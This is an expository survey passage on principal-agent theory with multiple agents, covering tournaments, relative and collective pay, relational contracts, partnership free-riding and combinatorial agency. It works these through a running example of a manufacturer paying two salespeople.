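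Green and Stokey (1983), in *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, show that when agents are risk-averse and face no common shock, the principal can do better with independent contracts than with a tournament. For each level of output, such a contract pays an agent a fixed amount that gives him the same satisfaction as that output would bring on average in the tournament. The agents have the same incentive to work but bear less risk, so the principal can pay them less on average.

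If the common shock is variable enough, the tournament is better, because it removes the risk from the shock and adds a smaller one. With enough agents, an agent's rank reveals almost exactly what they produced apart from the shock, and the principal does as well as if she could observe the shock. Green and Stokey also show that the best tournament does not depend on the distribution of the shock, so the manufacturer and her salespeople could disagree about how likely a recession is and still agree on the prizes.

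*Prizes and incentives* (Nalebuff and Stiglitz, 1983) presents a model in which conditions common to all agents also change how productive effort is. If a new technology makes every unit of work produce more, an employer who pays a piece rate has to renegotiate it, which is often slow and contentious. In a tournament, everyone works harder for the same prizes, because an extra hour of work now does more to put an agent ahead. Similarly, a teacher who grades on a curve doesn't need to adjust the grades if the test turns out to be hard.

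Nalebuff and Stiglitz find that a two-agent contest can beat the best linear individual scheme even when the agents' luck is unrelated. This is consistent with Green and Stokey's result, which allows independent contracts of any shape. Nalebuff and Stiglitz also show that the principal can usually improve a contest by requiring the winner to lead by some minimum margin. When each agent can only succeed or fail, this means paying nothing after a tie, which lowers the cost per agent from 2.5 to 1.5 in the running example. When there are many contestants, a penalty for coming last motivates them better than a prize for coming first.

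A contest also needs some individual luck. If luck hardly mattered, an agent who worked slightly harder than the rival would almost certainly win. Each agent would keep trying to outdo the other until the prize was no longer worth the work, and no stable pair of effort levels would exist.

None of these arguments justifies the tournament in the running example. A common shock makes the salespeople's results more alike, but each still succeeds 60 percent of the time, so independent pay is no riskier than before. Risk aversion makes the tournament much worse. For the agent who values a payment at its square root, winning would have to bring 5 more units of satisfaction than losing, because shirking lowers the chance of winning by only 0.2. The prize would be 25 and the average payment 12.5, compared with 5.5 under independent pay.

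### A prize the principal cannot withhold

A fixed prize makes more sense when the principal might lie. Suppose the manufacturer cares about how well the salespeople treat customers, which only she can judge. Under independent pay, she owes 5 if she reports that both did well and nothing if she reports that both did badly. She therefore has a reason to report bad work every quarter, and salespeople who expect this will not make an effort.

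Malcomson (1984) argues in *Work Incentives, Hierarchy, and Internal Labor Markets* that pay based on a ranking can provide incentives even when no one could enforce pay based on individual performance. In a tournament the manufacturer owes 5 whatever she reports, so understating someone's performance saves her nothing. A court only has to check that she paid the prize. It can't check whether she gave it to the right person, so the scheme doesn't protect against favoritism.

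With only one agent, the principal would have to get rid of the money another way. Fleckinger and colleagues describe a 2003 result by Bentley MacLeod, in which the principal always gives up a fixed sum and destroys it if the agent performs badly. In the running example, she would set aside 2.5 each quarter, pay it to the agent after a success and destroy it after a failure. Her cost would be 2.5, of which 1 is wasted on average. Madhav Rajan and Stefan Reichelstein pointed out in 2006 that with two agents she can give a failing agent's money to a successful colleague instead.

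The cheapest version in the running example combines the two ideas. The manufacturer puts 3.57 into a pool every quarter. She gives the pool to the better salesperson, tosses a coin if both succeed, and gives it to charity if both fail. This costs her 1.79 per agent, less than the 2.5 she pays when she also tosses a coin after two failures, because the salespeople gain nothing from failing together. She still pays 0.29 more per agent than she would with independent pay, because she has to make her reports believable.

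### When the principal also has work to do

A franchisor is supposed to advertise the brand, and a mall developer is supposed to keep the mall clean and maintain the parking. If nobody can verify this work, the principal faces moral hazard of her own. She may neglect the work if she has promised most of the proceeds to the agents.

Suppose a success is worth 5 to the manufacturer, and her advertising raises each working salesperson's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.6. Advertising then adds 0.4 successes per quarter across the two salespeople, worth 2 to the manufacturer before she pays them, and the contract determines how much of this she keeps.

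| Contract | Extra revenue from advertising | Extra bonuses | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent pay | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collective pay | 2.00 | 1.67 | 0.33 |
| Relative pay | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |
| Tournament | 2.00 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Collective pay gives the principal the weakest incentive to advertise because she owes two bonuses when both salespeople succeed, and advertising makes that outcome more likely. Under relative pay she owes a bonus only if one salesperson succeeds and the other fails, which happens in 48 percent of quarters whether she advertises or not. If advertising costs her 1.5, she will do it under relative pay or a tournament but not under the other two contracts. With other numbers, advertising could change the bonuses she expects to owe under relative pay, but a tournament always lets her keep the whole gain because the prize is fixed.

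*Monitoring the Principal with Multiple Agents* (Gupta and Romano, 1998) analyzes a principal whose work benefits two agents at once, as a franchisor's often does. It shows that some contracts lead all three parties to choose efficient effort without destroying money or bringing in an outsider. Each agent's pay depends on both results, even if the agents' luck is unrelated, because the two results together carry information about the principal's effort. *Incentive Contracts in Two-Sided Moral Hazards with Multiple Agents* (Al-Najjar, 1997) finds that the best contracts all but eliminate the principal's incentive problem when there are enough agents. For example, if about 60 of 100 salespeople would succeed when the manufacturer advertised and about 40 when she did not, and luck typically shifted the total by only about 5, her effort would be nearly visible in the results.

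### Bonuses that rest on trust

Now suppose that the manufacturer and both salespeople can see the results, but no court can verify them. She can still promise bonuses if the relationship is likely to last. If she breaks her promise, the salespeople can leave, and she loses the profit from their future work. Economists call this a relational contract.

Let V be the value of a success and δ the discount factor, the weight that the manufacturer puts on next quarter's profit relative to this quarter's. If both salespeople leave as soon as she cheats either of them, cheating costs her

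K = 2 × δ/(1 − δ) × (p1 V − expected pay per agent).

The fraction δ/(1 − δ) is the total weight on all later quarters. The principal keeps her promises only if the bonuses she owes at the end of a quarter never total more than K. Under collective pay, she owes two bonuses when both salespeople succeed, so 2w(S,S) ≤ K. Under relative pay, she never owes more than one, so w(S,F) ≤ K. With gamma = 0, both contracts cost 1.5 per salesperson and K is the same for both. The largest credible collective bonus is therefore K/2, half the largest credible relative bonus.

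Even so, collective pay needs less than twice as much trust, because the collective bonus that induces effort is smaller, at 4.17 instead of 6.25. The next table shows the largest total that the manufacturer might owe and the lowest discount factor at which she would pay it, assuming V = 5, which gives a profit of 1.5 per agent.

| Contract | Bonus or prize | Largest total owed | Lowest discount factor |
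|---|---|---|---|
| One prize, nothing if both fail | 3.57 | 3.57 | 0.54 |
| Independent pay | 2.50 | 5.00 | 0.63 |
| Relative pay | 6.25 | 6.25 | 0.68 |
| Collective pay | 4.17 | 8.33 | 0.74 |

Whether relative or collective pay requires more trust depends on how often agents succeed. If a working agent succeeded 80 percent of the time, succeeding alone would be so rare that the relative bonus would have to be 8.33, while the two collective bonuses would total only 4.17. The single prize requires the least trust in either case. Under independent pay, the manufacturer's credibility limits what she can promise only when both salespeople succeed, and she could credibly promise more to one who succeeds alone. A single prize lets her do this because she owes the same total whenever anyone succeeds.

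Levin (2002), in *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, generalizes this result to any number of employees and many levels of performance. The best contract is a modified tournament that gives a fixed prize to at most one employee, even if luck affects each employee's results independently. The firm can credibly promise only a limited total in bonuses, so it gives the whole amount to the employee whose result is the strongest evidence of effort. This depends on employees reacting to how the firm treats others. If each employee leaves only when the firm breaks its promise to that employee, the limit applies to each bonus separately and independent pay is best.

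Such collective loyalty can hurt the firm when business conditions change. If it has to lay somebody off, the remaining employees may see a broken promise and stop working too. Levin uses this to explain why some firms make separate commitments to different groups. In the 1980s and 1990s, for example, Microsoft employed thousands of long-serving "permatemps", who wore badges of a different color and weren't invited to the company picnic. The firm also needs to keep a good share of the profits, because its promises are credible only if it would lose enough by breaking them. A larger share for one employee gives that employee more reason to work, but leaves the firm with less to lose if it breaks its promises to the others.

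How much the principal loses by cheating also depends on what happens afterwards. *Team Incentives in Relational Employment Contracts* (Kvaløy and Olsen 2005) assumes that the agents stay on after a broken promise but earn nothing and make no effort. With the numbers above, the manufacturer would still get 1 per agent from lucky successes. Because she has less to lose, the lowest discount factor at which she keeps her promise rises from 0.54 to 0.78 for the single prize and from 0.74 to 0.89 for collective pay.

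Kvaløy and Olsen also let the agents watch and discipline each other, which makes collective pay cheaper if the agents are patient. Only patient parties can sustain a relational contract when effort adds little value, and patience favors collective pay. As effort adds more value, less patient parties can sustain a contract too, so relative pay becomes more common. They suggest this could help explain why group bonuses are typical of blue-collar work, while individual bonuses and promotion contests are more common in higher-level jobs.

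### Help and sabotage

Relative pay discourages help and rewards sabotage, which is a serious drawback when agents can affect each other's results on purpose. Help and sabotage are separate actions, such as passing a customer to a colleague or hiding one from them, while the spillovers considered earlier were by-products of an agent's work on their own task. The next table shows how an agent's expected pay changes when they raise or lower the other agent's chance of success by 0.1, if both agents work.

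| Contract | Helping the other agent | Sabotaging the other agent |
|---|---|---|
| Independent pay | 0 | 0 |
| Relative pay | −0.38 | +0.38 |
| Tournament | −0.25 | +0.25 |
| Collective pay | +0.25 | −0.25 |

Edward Lazear raised this problem in his 1989 work on relative pay, and Hideshi Itoh studied incentives to help in 1991. Fleckinger and colleagues cite both among the papers that find collective pay more effective at encouraging help and preventing sabotage.

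If sabotage costs each salesperson 0.1 in a tournament, both will sabotage each other. Each then succeeds 50 percent of the time instead of 60, and each still wins half the prizes. Both are therefore 0.1 worse off, and the manufacturer loses successes worth 1 per quarter. A smaller prize would make sabotage less tempting, but with any prize below 5 the salespeople would stop working.

Collective pay can induce help, but the principal may not want to pay for it. Suppose helping costs an agent 0.2 and raises the other's chance of success by 0.1, whether or not the other works. If both agents work and help, each succeeds with probability 0.7. The cheapest contract pays only for joint success. An agent who neither works nor helps lowers the chance of joint success from 0.49 to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and saves 1.2, so the bonus has to be 1.2/0.31 = 3.87. This costs the principal 1.90 per agent on average,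 or 0.40 more than having two agents who only do their own tasks. Help produces 0.1 more successes per agent, so she wants it if a success is worth more than about 4, even though help is worth the effort whenever a success is worth more than 2.

If helping costs an agent 0.4 instead, the principal mainly has to deter agents from doing only their own task. Joint success is poor evidence of help, because the other agent would usually have succeeded without it. The bonus rises to 5.71 and the cost per agent to 2.80. The principal therefore prefers specialists unless a success is worth at least 13, although helping would be efficient whenever a success is worth more than 4.

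Correlated luck is another reason to prefer specialists. With gamma = 0.04, specialists on relative pay cost 1.25 per agent, while agents who help each other need collective pay, which costs 2.05 even if their disutility from helping is only 0.2. The manufacturer would want her salespeople to help each other only if a success were worth at least about 8, twice the threshold without the correlation.

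## Free-riding when only the joint result is seen

Awarding prizes or individual bonuses requires knowing whose task succeeded. When several lawyers argue one case, or several researchers make one discovery, there may be only a joint result to pay for. The problem is easiest to see in a partnership, whose members share everything they produce and have no principal. Legros (1989) lists law firms, medical group practices and worker cooperatives among the examples in *Efficiency and Stability in Partnerships*.

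### Why partners work too little

Suppose n partners choose their effort and luck plays no part. Partner i's effort a_i costs v_i(a_i), the team produces x, and partner i receives s_i(x). Efficiency requires each partner to work until the last bit of effort costs as much as it produces:

∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i).

But a partner counts only the part of the extra output that he will receive, and stops where

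s_i′(x) ∂x/∂a_i = v_i′(a_i).

The two conditions agree only if s_i′(x) = 1, so every partner would have to receive all of any extra output. If the partners divide exactly what they produce, which economists call budget balance, their marginal shares add up to 1, so two or more partners can't each have a marginal share of 1. This is the core of Holmström's 1982 theorem that no budget-balancing sharing rule leads partners to choose efficient effort.

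The argument so far covers only smooth sharing rules, but partners might prefer a rule that cuts pay sharply when output is too low. The complete proof, which Border sets out, shows that such a rule doesn't work either. Take two partners whose output is the sum of their efforts, where effort a costs a partner a²/2. Efficient effort is 1 each, for an output of 2. A partner who cuts effort to 0.9 saves 0.095, so his pay must fall by at least that much when output is 1.9. Nobody can tell which partner slacked off, so the other's pay must fall by at least 0.095 too. Total pay must then fall by at least 0.19, but output has fallen by only 0.1.

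If n such partners share equally, each earns 1/n from an extra unit of output and supplies effort of 1/n instead of 1. Total output is therefore 1, however many partners there are. The surplus (output minus the cost of effort) is 1 − 1/(2n) instead of n/2.

| Partners | Effort of each | Output | Surplus | Efficient surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 5 |

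Unequal percentages would lower the total surplus, because output would still be 1 but spreading the effort less evenly would increase its total disutility. In this example, each of ten partners gets a surplus of 0.095 and would be better off working alone, with a surplus of 0.5. Real partnerships presumably gain something from working together, and Legros cites Sherwin Rosen, who inferred from their survival that the losses must be tolerable.

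The two salespeople would have the same problem if they owned the business and split the proceeds. If a success is worth 4, effort adds 1.6 to the expected proceeds and costs 1, but the person who makes the effort receives only half the gain, or 0.8, so both shirk. They would work only if a success were worth at least 5, and ten salespeople only if it were worth at least 25.

### An outsider who takes the difference

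Holmström's remedy is to give up budget balance. The partners bring in an outsider, who takes the output if it falls short of the efficient level. In the two-partner example, each receives 1 if output is at least 2 and nothing otherwise. A partner who works keeps 0.5 after the cost of effort, but would lose the whole payment by cutting effort even slightly. So both work, and the outsider receives nothing.

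In Holmström's theory, the outsider is useful even without observing anyone's effort, because having an outsider allows the workers' total pay to fall by more than output does. Alchian and Demsetz had instead explained the head of a firm as a monitor. Outside shareholders can fill the role Holmström describes even though, as Fleckinger and colleagues point out, they often know little about a company's operations.

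One objection is that the outsider profits when the team fails. Eswaran and Kotwal (1984), in *The Moral Hazard of Budget-Breaking*, argue that this creates a new moral hazard problem and explains why firms rely more on supervision, even though supervision uses up resources. For example, the outsider could secretly pay one of the two partners 1.2 to cut effort to 0.9. The partner would end up with 0.795 instead of 0.5, and the outsider would collect 1.9 and keep 0.7 after the bribe. With ten partners, the same bribe would earn the outsider 8.7.

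Legros mentions that the outsider could be a charity, which might be less inclined to bribe anyone. An owner who gains from success is a better safeguard, but only if success is valuable enough. A manufacturer might pay two salespeople 4.17 each if both succeed and nothing if only one does. If each success is worth 4 to her, she makes 4 when one succeeds and loses 0.33 when both do. She prefers joint success only if each success is worth more than 8.33.

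The partners must also keep to the agreement, but if output is 1.9, they would rather cancel the contract and share the money. An outsider with a claim to the money will object, which is why Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, describes the manager in this scheme as an agent of the agents. Legros doubts that partners would sign away their property. He notes that actual partners generally share all their profit, so the theory does not explain why partnerships exist.

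The scheme also has other equilibria. In one, neither partner works, because if one does nothing, the other would have to supply effort of 2, at a cost of 2, to earn 1. In another, one partner supplies 0.6 and the other 1.4. The team reaches its target, but the first partner nets 0.82 and the second only 0.02. Both partners would rather work equally than not at all, which is some reason to expect them to avoid the first equilibrium. The unequal one is harder to rule out, because the partner who does less prefers it to equal work.

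Group penalties are more costly when results depend partly on luck. Without luck, a penalty can be harsh because nobody ever pays it. With luck, salespeople paid only for joint success get nothing in 64 percent of quarters, even when both work. If a success is worth 4, the outsider expects to gain 1.8 per quarter and could pay the salespeople up to that amount in advance. Risk-averse salespeople would also want extra pay for the uncertainty, and no scheme can fine them more than they own.

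Rasmusen shows that risk-averse partners can deter shirking without an outsider. If output falls short, they hold a lottery for it. All the money stays in the team, but each partner values a risky share less than a certain one, so the lottery can deter everyone at once. Suppose each of ten partners gets satisfaction equal to the square root of the money they receive, minus one unit if they work. The team produces 40 if everyone works and 36 if one partner shirks. When everyone works, each receives 4, which gives 2 units of satisfaction before subtracting the unit for effort.

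| Rule after a shortfall | Average satisfaction from pay | Loss from shirking |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone receives 3.6 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| One random partner receives nothing, the others 4 each | 1.80 | 0.20 |
| One random partner receives 36, the others nothing | 0.60 | 1.40 |

Only the last rule, which Rasmusen calls the massacre contract, takes away more than the one unit that a shirker saves. He proves that, for identical partners, this contract achieves efficiency whenever any budget-balancing contract can. Random penalties can achieve efficiency among risk-averse partners if they have enough wealth to lose or are risk-averse enough.

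Before the draw, however, all the partners would prefer to cancel it. Rasmusen suggests holding the draw after they have chosen their effort but before they learn the output. If all the partners have worked, none has a reason to fear the draw, so anyone who objects must have shirked.

### When partners can share efficiently

Other exceptions don't depend on risk aversion. In the proof of Holmström's theorem, either partner could have caused the shortfall, so the rule had to punish both. Legros and Matthews (1993), in *Efficient and nearly efficient partnerships*, give the exact condition for efficient sharing when luck plays no part. Miller (1997) restates it in *Efficiency in Partnerships with Joint Monitoring*. Let a_i(y) be the effort with which partner i alone would bring output to y while the others work efficiently. Efficient sharing is possible if and only if, for every such y,

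y − Σ v_i(a_i(y)) ≤ x(a*) − Σ v_i(a_i*),

where a* stands for the efficient efforts. To deter partner i, the rule must ensure that his share of y minus v_i(a_i(y)) is no more than he gets by working. Adding these requirements across partners gives the condition. In the two-partner example, the left side is 1.9 − 0.81 = 1.09 at an output of 1.9, while the right side is 1, so efficient sharing is impossible.

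The obstacle disappears if only one partner could have caused the shortfall. Suppose two partners can each work fully or not at all, and that the first adds 1 to output by working and the second adds 1.1. If output is 1, the second partner must have shirked, and all the output can go to the first. Legros and Matthews show that partnerships with a finite number of possible actions can generally sustain efficiency.

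They also find that efficiency is possible when output depends on the smallest contribution. If output is twice the smaller of two partners' efforts, a partner who cuts his effort from 1 to 0.9 lowers output by 0.2. With an equal share, he loses 0.1, slightly more than the 0.095 he saves by working less.

Even smooth partnerships can come close to efficiency if one partner occasionally idles on purpose. In the earlier example, where output is the sum of two efforts, suppose partner A idles at random one time in ten and otherwise supplies effort of 1. If partner B always supplies 1, output is 1 when A idles and 2 otherwise. If B slacks off while A is idle, output falls below 1, which A could not have caused alone, so B gets nothing and pays A a fine.

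For outputs between 1 and 2, A's pay covers the cost of the effort A would have needed if B worked, plus 0.5. A is therefore willing to idle at random, and B receives the rest. A fine of about 2.1 is enough to keep B working, and the team achieves 95 percent of the efficient surplus. If A idled one time in a hundred, the team would achieve 99.5 percent, but the fine would have to be about 25. B must be able to pay the fine in either case, although B never has to pay it in equilibrium.

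When output is partly random, a poor result seldom proves who shirked, but it can be more likely if one partner shirks than if another does. Legros and Matsushima (1991), in *Efficiency in partnerships*, give the condition for efficient sharing in this case. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet (1998), in *Linear Inequality Methods to Enforce Partnerships under Uncertainty*, state it as a limit on a ratio. The ratio is the partners' combined gain from deviating, divided by a measure of how differently their deviations affect the probabilities of each output.

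Suppose an engineer and a designer develop a product that brings in 0, 6 or 12. The engineer's effort prevents failures, and the designer's effort turns moderate sales into good ones.

| | Brings in 0 | Brings in 6 | Brings in 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Only the engineer shirks | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Only the designer shirks | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

When either partner shirks, the team loses 1.2, but under an equal split that partner loses only 0.6, which is less than the effort cost of 1. If the engineer instead receives the first 6 of the team's earnings and the designer receives anything beyond that, each bears the full loss of 1.2 from shirking. Both therefore work, and their payments add up to exactly what the team earns.

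The two salespeople can't use such a rule if they see only their total sales, because the chances of zero, one and two successes change in the same way whichever of them shirks. If a success is worth 4, any sharing rule gives them incentives that add up to 1.6, but each needs 1. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet describe a similar example by Radner, Myerson and Maskin, in which output is either high or low. The partners in that example fall short of efficiency even if they work together indefinitely and are very patient. Efficient sharing is always possible in their model if the budget has to balance only on average, but somebody outside the team must cover the deficits.

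Measuring more dimensions of output can also help. In *Joint Production in Teams*, Battaglini (2004) considers n agents and m dimensions of output. Efficient sharing with limited liability is generally possible if and only if the total number of effort dimensions, divided by n − 1, is less than m. If each agent's effort has one dimension, two agents need three dimensions of output, while three or more agents need only two.

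The formula comes from counting dimensions. As one agent varies their effort, the team's output traces a curve. If few outputs lie on every agent's curve, then most deviations lead to an output that at least one agent could not have caused. That agent can receive what the others forfeit.

Gershkov, Li and Schweinzer (2009), in *Efficient Tournaments within Teams*, show that partners can also reach efficient effort while keeping all output in the team if they have a noisy signal of who worked hardest. With two equal partners, an even split provides half of the necessary incentive, and the prospect of a larger share for whoever appears to have worked harder provides the rest.

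### Two meanings of free-riding

People often confuse two losses from free-riding. Under a given sharing rule, agents may put in too little effort, as when ten equal partners each supply a tenth of the efficient amount. Separately, a principal who wants full effort may have to pay more because she sees only the joint result. The first loss can be large even when the second is zero.

If the two salespeople are equal partners and a success is worth 4, they both shirk and bring in an average of 1.6 per quarter. If a manufacturer employs them under the collective contract, both working is an equilibrium, and they bring in an average of 4.8. The manufacturer pays them no more than she would if she could see who had succeeded.

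Fleckinger and colleagues prove that the principal loses nothing by seeing only the total whenever collective pay would be the cheapest contract even if she could see each agent's result. This is the case, for example, when efforts are complementary or the agents' luck is negatively correlated. But with gamma = 0.04, relative pay would be cheaper, so not knowing who succeeded costs her 0.42 per agent. These comparisons assume that the agents play the equilibrium she prefers.

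Evidence that people slack off under profit-sharing therefore doesn't show that a principal would have to pay a premium for teamwork. The two losses also change differently with team size. Ten salespeople who split the proceeds will work only if a success is worth at least 25, but a principal could induce effort at an expected payment of 1.5 each by paying only when all ten succeed. Each bonus would have to be 248, and she would pay it in about one of every 165 quarters. Such a contract is unrealistic, because agents would have to trust her to pay such a large bonus and be indifferent to the enormous risk.

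*Diseconomies of Scale in Employment Contracts* (Rasmusen and Zenger, 1990) finds that small teams can write more efficient contracts than large ones when the principal sees only joint output. In the running example, one shirker lowers the average number of successes by 0.4 whatever the team's size. Luck typically moves the total by about 0.7 in a team of two and by 1.5 in a team of ten, so shirking is harder to detect in the larger team. The paper also reports that its result is consistent with data from the US Current Population Survey.

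### Free-riding on reputation

People also work to impress future employers, an incentive economists call career concerns. Colleagues often have similar training or come from the same pool of applicants, so one colleague's success is evidence that the others are talented too. This can weaken incentives even when each person's results are visible.

Fleckinger and colleagues show the effect in a simple model. Two agents are either both talented or both unskilled, with equal probability, and nobody knows which. A talented agent who works always succeeds, and an unskilled agent who shirks always fails. A talented agent who shirks and an unskilled agent who works each succeed with probability p. After the first period, employers compete by offering fixed wages, so both agents shirk in the second. Each agent's wage equals the output employers expect from a shirking agent with that record. In the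 next table, p is 0.5, a success is worth 60, and the other agent works in the first period.

| | Employers judge each agent alone | Employers judge the agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Wage after the best record | 20 | 24 |
| Average wage if this agent worked | 15 | 15 |
| Average wage if this agent shirked | 5 | 6 |
| Reward for effort | 10 | 9 |

When employers judge the agents together, the best record is two successes, which is stronger evidence of talent than one. A shirking agent who gets lucky receives 24 instead of 20 because of the other's success. If the future counts as much as the present and effort costs 9.5, agents work only when employers judge them separately. Employers would benefit from ignoring colleagues' records, but once the results are known, each has a reason to use all of them.

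*Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim 2026) studies what a principal should reveal about agents' outputs. Each agent's output is the sum of talent, effort and luck, and the agents' talents are correlated. The principal commits in advance to a rating system, and future employers pay each agent according to the talent they infer from the ratings. A colleague's high output raises employers' estimate of an agent's talent, but it also makes the agent's own high output weaker evidence of effort. If each agent's future employers see only that agent's rating, the principal gets more effort by revealing only the agent's own output than by revealing everyone's.

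She can often do better still with a rating that also uses colleagues' output. If luck is independent across agents and all variables are normally distributed, the best confidential rating for an agent rises with colleagues' success when luck varies more than talent, and falls with it when talent varies more. For two identical agents with a talent correlation of 0.9 and an effort cost of a²/2, Yildirim's formulas give the efforts below, compared with an efficient effort of 1.

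| Variance of luck relative to talent | Both outputs revealed | Own output only | Best confidential rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

If every employer can see every rating and the agents are identical, the principal does best by revealing everything, as in the second column. She therefore prefers confidential ratings. The agents prefer public ones, because they work less for the same average wage. Yildirim suggests that the same conflict of interest lies behind disputes over pay secrecy.

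The principal's policy on ratings also affects whom she should hire. In the first row of the table, lowering the talent correlation to 0.5 would raise effort from 0.58 to 0.76 if she reveals both outputs, but lower it from 0.89 to 0.82 under the best confidential rating. A firm whose employees' results are public therefore has a reason to hire people with different skills, while a firm that controls what outsiders see gets more effort from people with similar skills.

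## How the cost of incentives depends on the way tasks combine

A principal who knows her team's total output can tell two successes from one, but sometimes she learns less than that. Suppose the two salespeople are courting the same customer, which has an office in each city. Each salesperson has to persuade the local office, and the manufacturer only finds out whether the customer places an order. Getting both salespeople to work costs her 3.0 in expected pay if both offices have to agree, and 10.5 if either office can place the order.

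Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan introduced a model of such problems in *Combinatorial Agency* (2006). Each agent's task succeeds or fails, a fixed rule determines from these results whether the project succeeds, and pay can depend only on the project's result. They had computer networks in mind as well as firms. A message crosses a chain of links only if every link forwards it, but with several parallel routes, one working route is enough. Babaioff, Feldman and colleagues, including the economist Eyal Winter, extended the analysis in *Combinatorial agency* (2012). In Winter's earlier model of teams, the principal always wants everyone to work, whereas in this model she also chooses whom to hire.

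### The bonus for a joint project

Let t(S) be the probability that the project succeeds if the agents in group S work and everybody else shirks. The principal pays agent i a bonus b_i if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. An agent in S is willing to work if

b_i t(S) − c_i ≥ b_i t(S without i),

so the smallest bonus that induces effort is

b_i = c_i / [t(S) − t(S without i)].

The denominator is the agent's marginal effect, the amount by which their effort raises the project's chance of success when the other agents in S work. Agents outside S get no bonus, although their tasks may still succeed by luck. The choice of S determines the bonuses, so the principal only has to decide which agents to pay enough to work.

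| | Both must succeed | One is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an order if nobody works | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| Chance if one salesperson works | 0.12 | 0.68 |
| Chance if both work | 0.36 | 0.84 |
| Marginal effect of each when both work | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Bonus for each | 4.17 | 6.25 |
| Total expected pay | 3.0 | 10.5 |

When both tasks must succeed, a colleague's effort raises the marginal effect of an agent's own effort from 0.08 to 0.24. When one success is enough, a colleague's effort lowers that effect from 0.32 to 0.16, because the order will probably come in anyway. The bonus therefore has to be larger in this case, and the manufacturer pays it far more often. An agent who shirks while the other works still collects 6.25 in 68 percent of quarters, so each working agent keeps a rent of 4.25, compared with 0.5 when both tasks must succeed.

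Incentives can cost more when workers are better. If each salesperson succeeded 80 percent of the time when working, instead of 60, the total cost when one success is enough would rise from 10.5 to 16.0, because each could rely on the other even more. Adding workers also raises the cost. With three salespeople and the original 60 percent success rate, the total would be 43.9 when one success is enough and 4.5 when all three must succeed.

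### What individual results are worth

If the manufacturer could see each salesperson's result, she could get both to work for 3.0 under either rule. Seeing individual results would therefore save her nothing when both tasks must succeed, and 7.5 per quarter when one success is enough. It saves nothing in the first case because she can already infer from an order that both salespeople succeeded. This is an instance of the result by Fleckinger and colleagues on when collective pay makes individual outcomes unnecessary.

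When one success is enough for an order, the manufacturer ends up paying each salesperson for orders in quarters when only the other one succeeded. Those quarters make up 24 percent of all quarters if the salesperson works and 48 percent if he shirks, so paying for them rewards shirking.

She could avoid this without knowing who succeeded. If she learned only how many offices had agreed, she could use the collective contract and pay 3.0 again. The contract would look odd because she would pay nothing in many quarters in which the project succeeded, but it would reward the result that is the best evidence of effort.

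The comparison assumes partial implementation, which requires only that there be an equilibrium in which both salespeople work. The collective contract also has an equilibrium in which both shirk. The expensive contract for the other project does not, because at a bonus of 6.25 a salesperson strictly prefers to work if the other shirks. The difference between 3.0 and 10.5 would therefore be smaller if the manufacturer insisted on unique implementation, where both working must be the only equilibrium.

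### Hiring as the project becomes more valuable

Let v be the value of the order to the manufacturer. When both tasks must succeed, her expected profit is 0.04v if she hires nobody, 0.12v − 1.5 if she hires one salesperson, and 0.36v − 3 if she hires both. She hires nobody until v reaches 9.4, and then hires both. Hiring only one is never best, because one person's effort adds little to the chance of success when the other shirks.

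When one success is enough, the corresponding profits are 0.36v, 0.68v − 2.125 and 0.84v − 10.5. She hires the first salesperson when v reaches 6.6 and the second when it reaches 52.3. The next table shows how these thresholds depend on what she can observe.

| What the principal sees | Both must succeed: hires both at | One is enough: hires the first at | One is enough: hires the second at |
|---|---|---|---|
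| Effort | 6.25 | 3.1 | 6.25 |
| Individual results | 9.4 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Only the project's result | 9.4 | 6.6 | 52.3 |

The last column shows the most striking loss. For any order worth between 6.25 and 52.3, a second salesperson's effort is worth its cost, but the manufacturer does without it because she would have to pay both salespeople much more to get it.

Babaioff and colleagues prove that the same patterns hold for any number of identical agents. If every task must succeed, the principal goes from hiring nobody to hiring everyone at a single value of v. If one success is enough, she adds agents one at a time as v rises. Both patterns also hold when she can observe effort, although the thresholds are then lower.

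They also give exact conditions for each pattern when effort costs every agent the same. Let Q(S) be the total expected pay needed to make group S work, and let N be the whole team. The principal goes straight from nobody to everyone if and only if, for every smaller group S with at least one member,

Q(S)/Q(N) > [t(S) − t(nobody)] / [t(N) − t(nobody)].

In words, any smaller group accounts for a larger share of the full team's pay than of the full team's improvement. When both tasks must succeed, one salesperson costs half as much as two but delivers only a quarter of the improvement. At the other extreme, a principal with interchangeable agents hires them one by one if and only if the extra pay per unit of extra success probability rises with every hire. When one success is enough, this ratio gives hiring thresholds of 2.125/0.32 = 6.6 for the first salesperson and 8.375/0.16 = 52.3 for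 the second.

A project has increasing returns if each agent's marginal effect on its chance of success grows as others work harder, which makes efforts complements in production. With decreasing returns, the marginal effect shrinks and efforts are substitutes. If the principal can observe effort, increasing returns guarantee that the principal hires either all the agents or none. They do not guarantee this when effort is hidden, because pay then depends on the marginal effect relative to the probability of paying the bonus. The incentive efficiency of the project's success is an agent's marginal effect divided by the chance of success when that agent works. If this ratio never falls as more agents work, all-or-nothing hiring is guaranteed even with hidden effort.

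Many rules lie between the two extremes. Suppose three salespeople each have the usual chances, and the customer orders if at least two of three offices agree. The manufacturer hires nobody until v reaches 11.6, then two salespeople at once, and the third at 31.5. The first two salespeople's efforts complement each other, while the third's mostly protects against one of them failing. Based on simulations, Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan conjectured that majority rules follow this pattern, with a first group of some size hired together and the others added one by one. Jain and Parkes (2011), in *Combinatorial Agency of Threshold Functions*, confirmed the pattern by analysing threshold rules, which require some minimum number of tasks to succeed.

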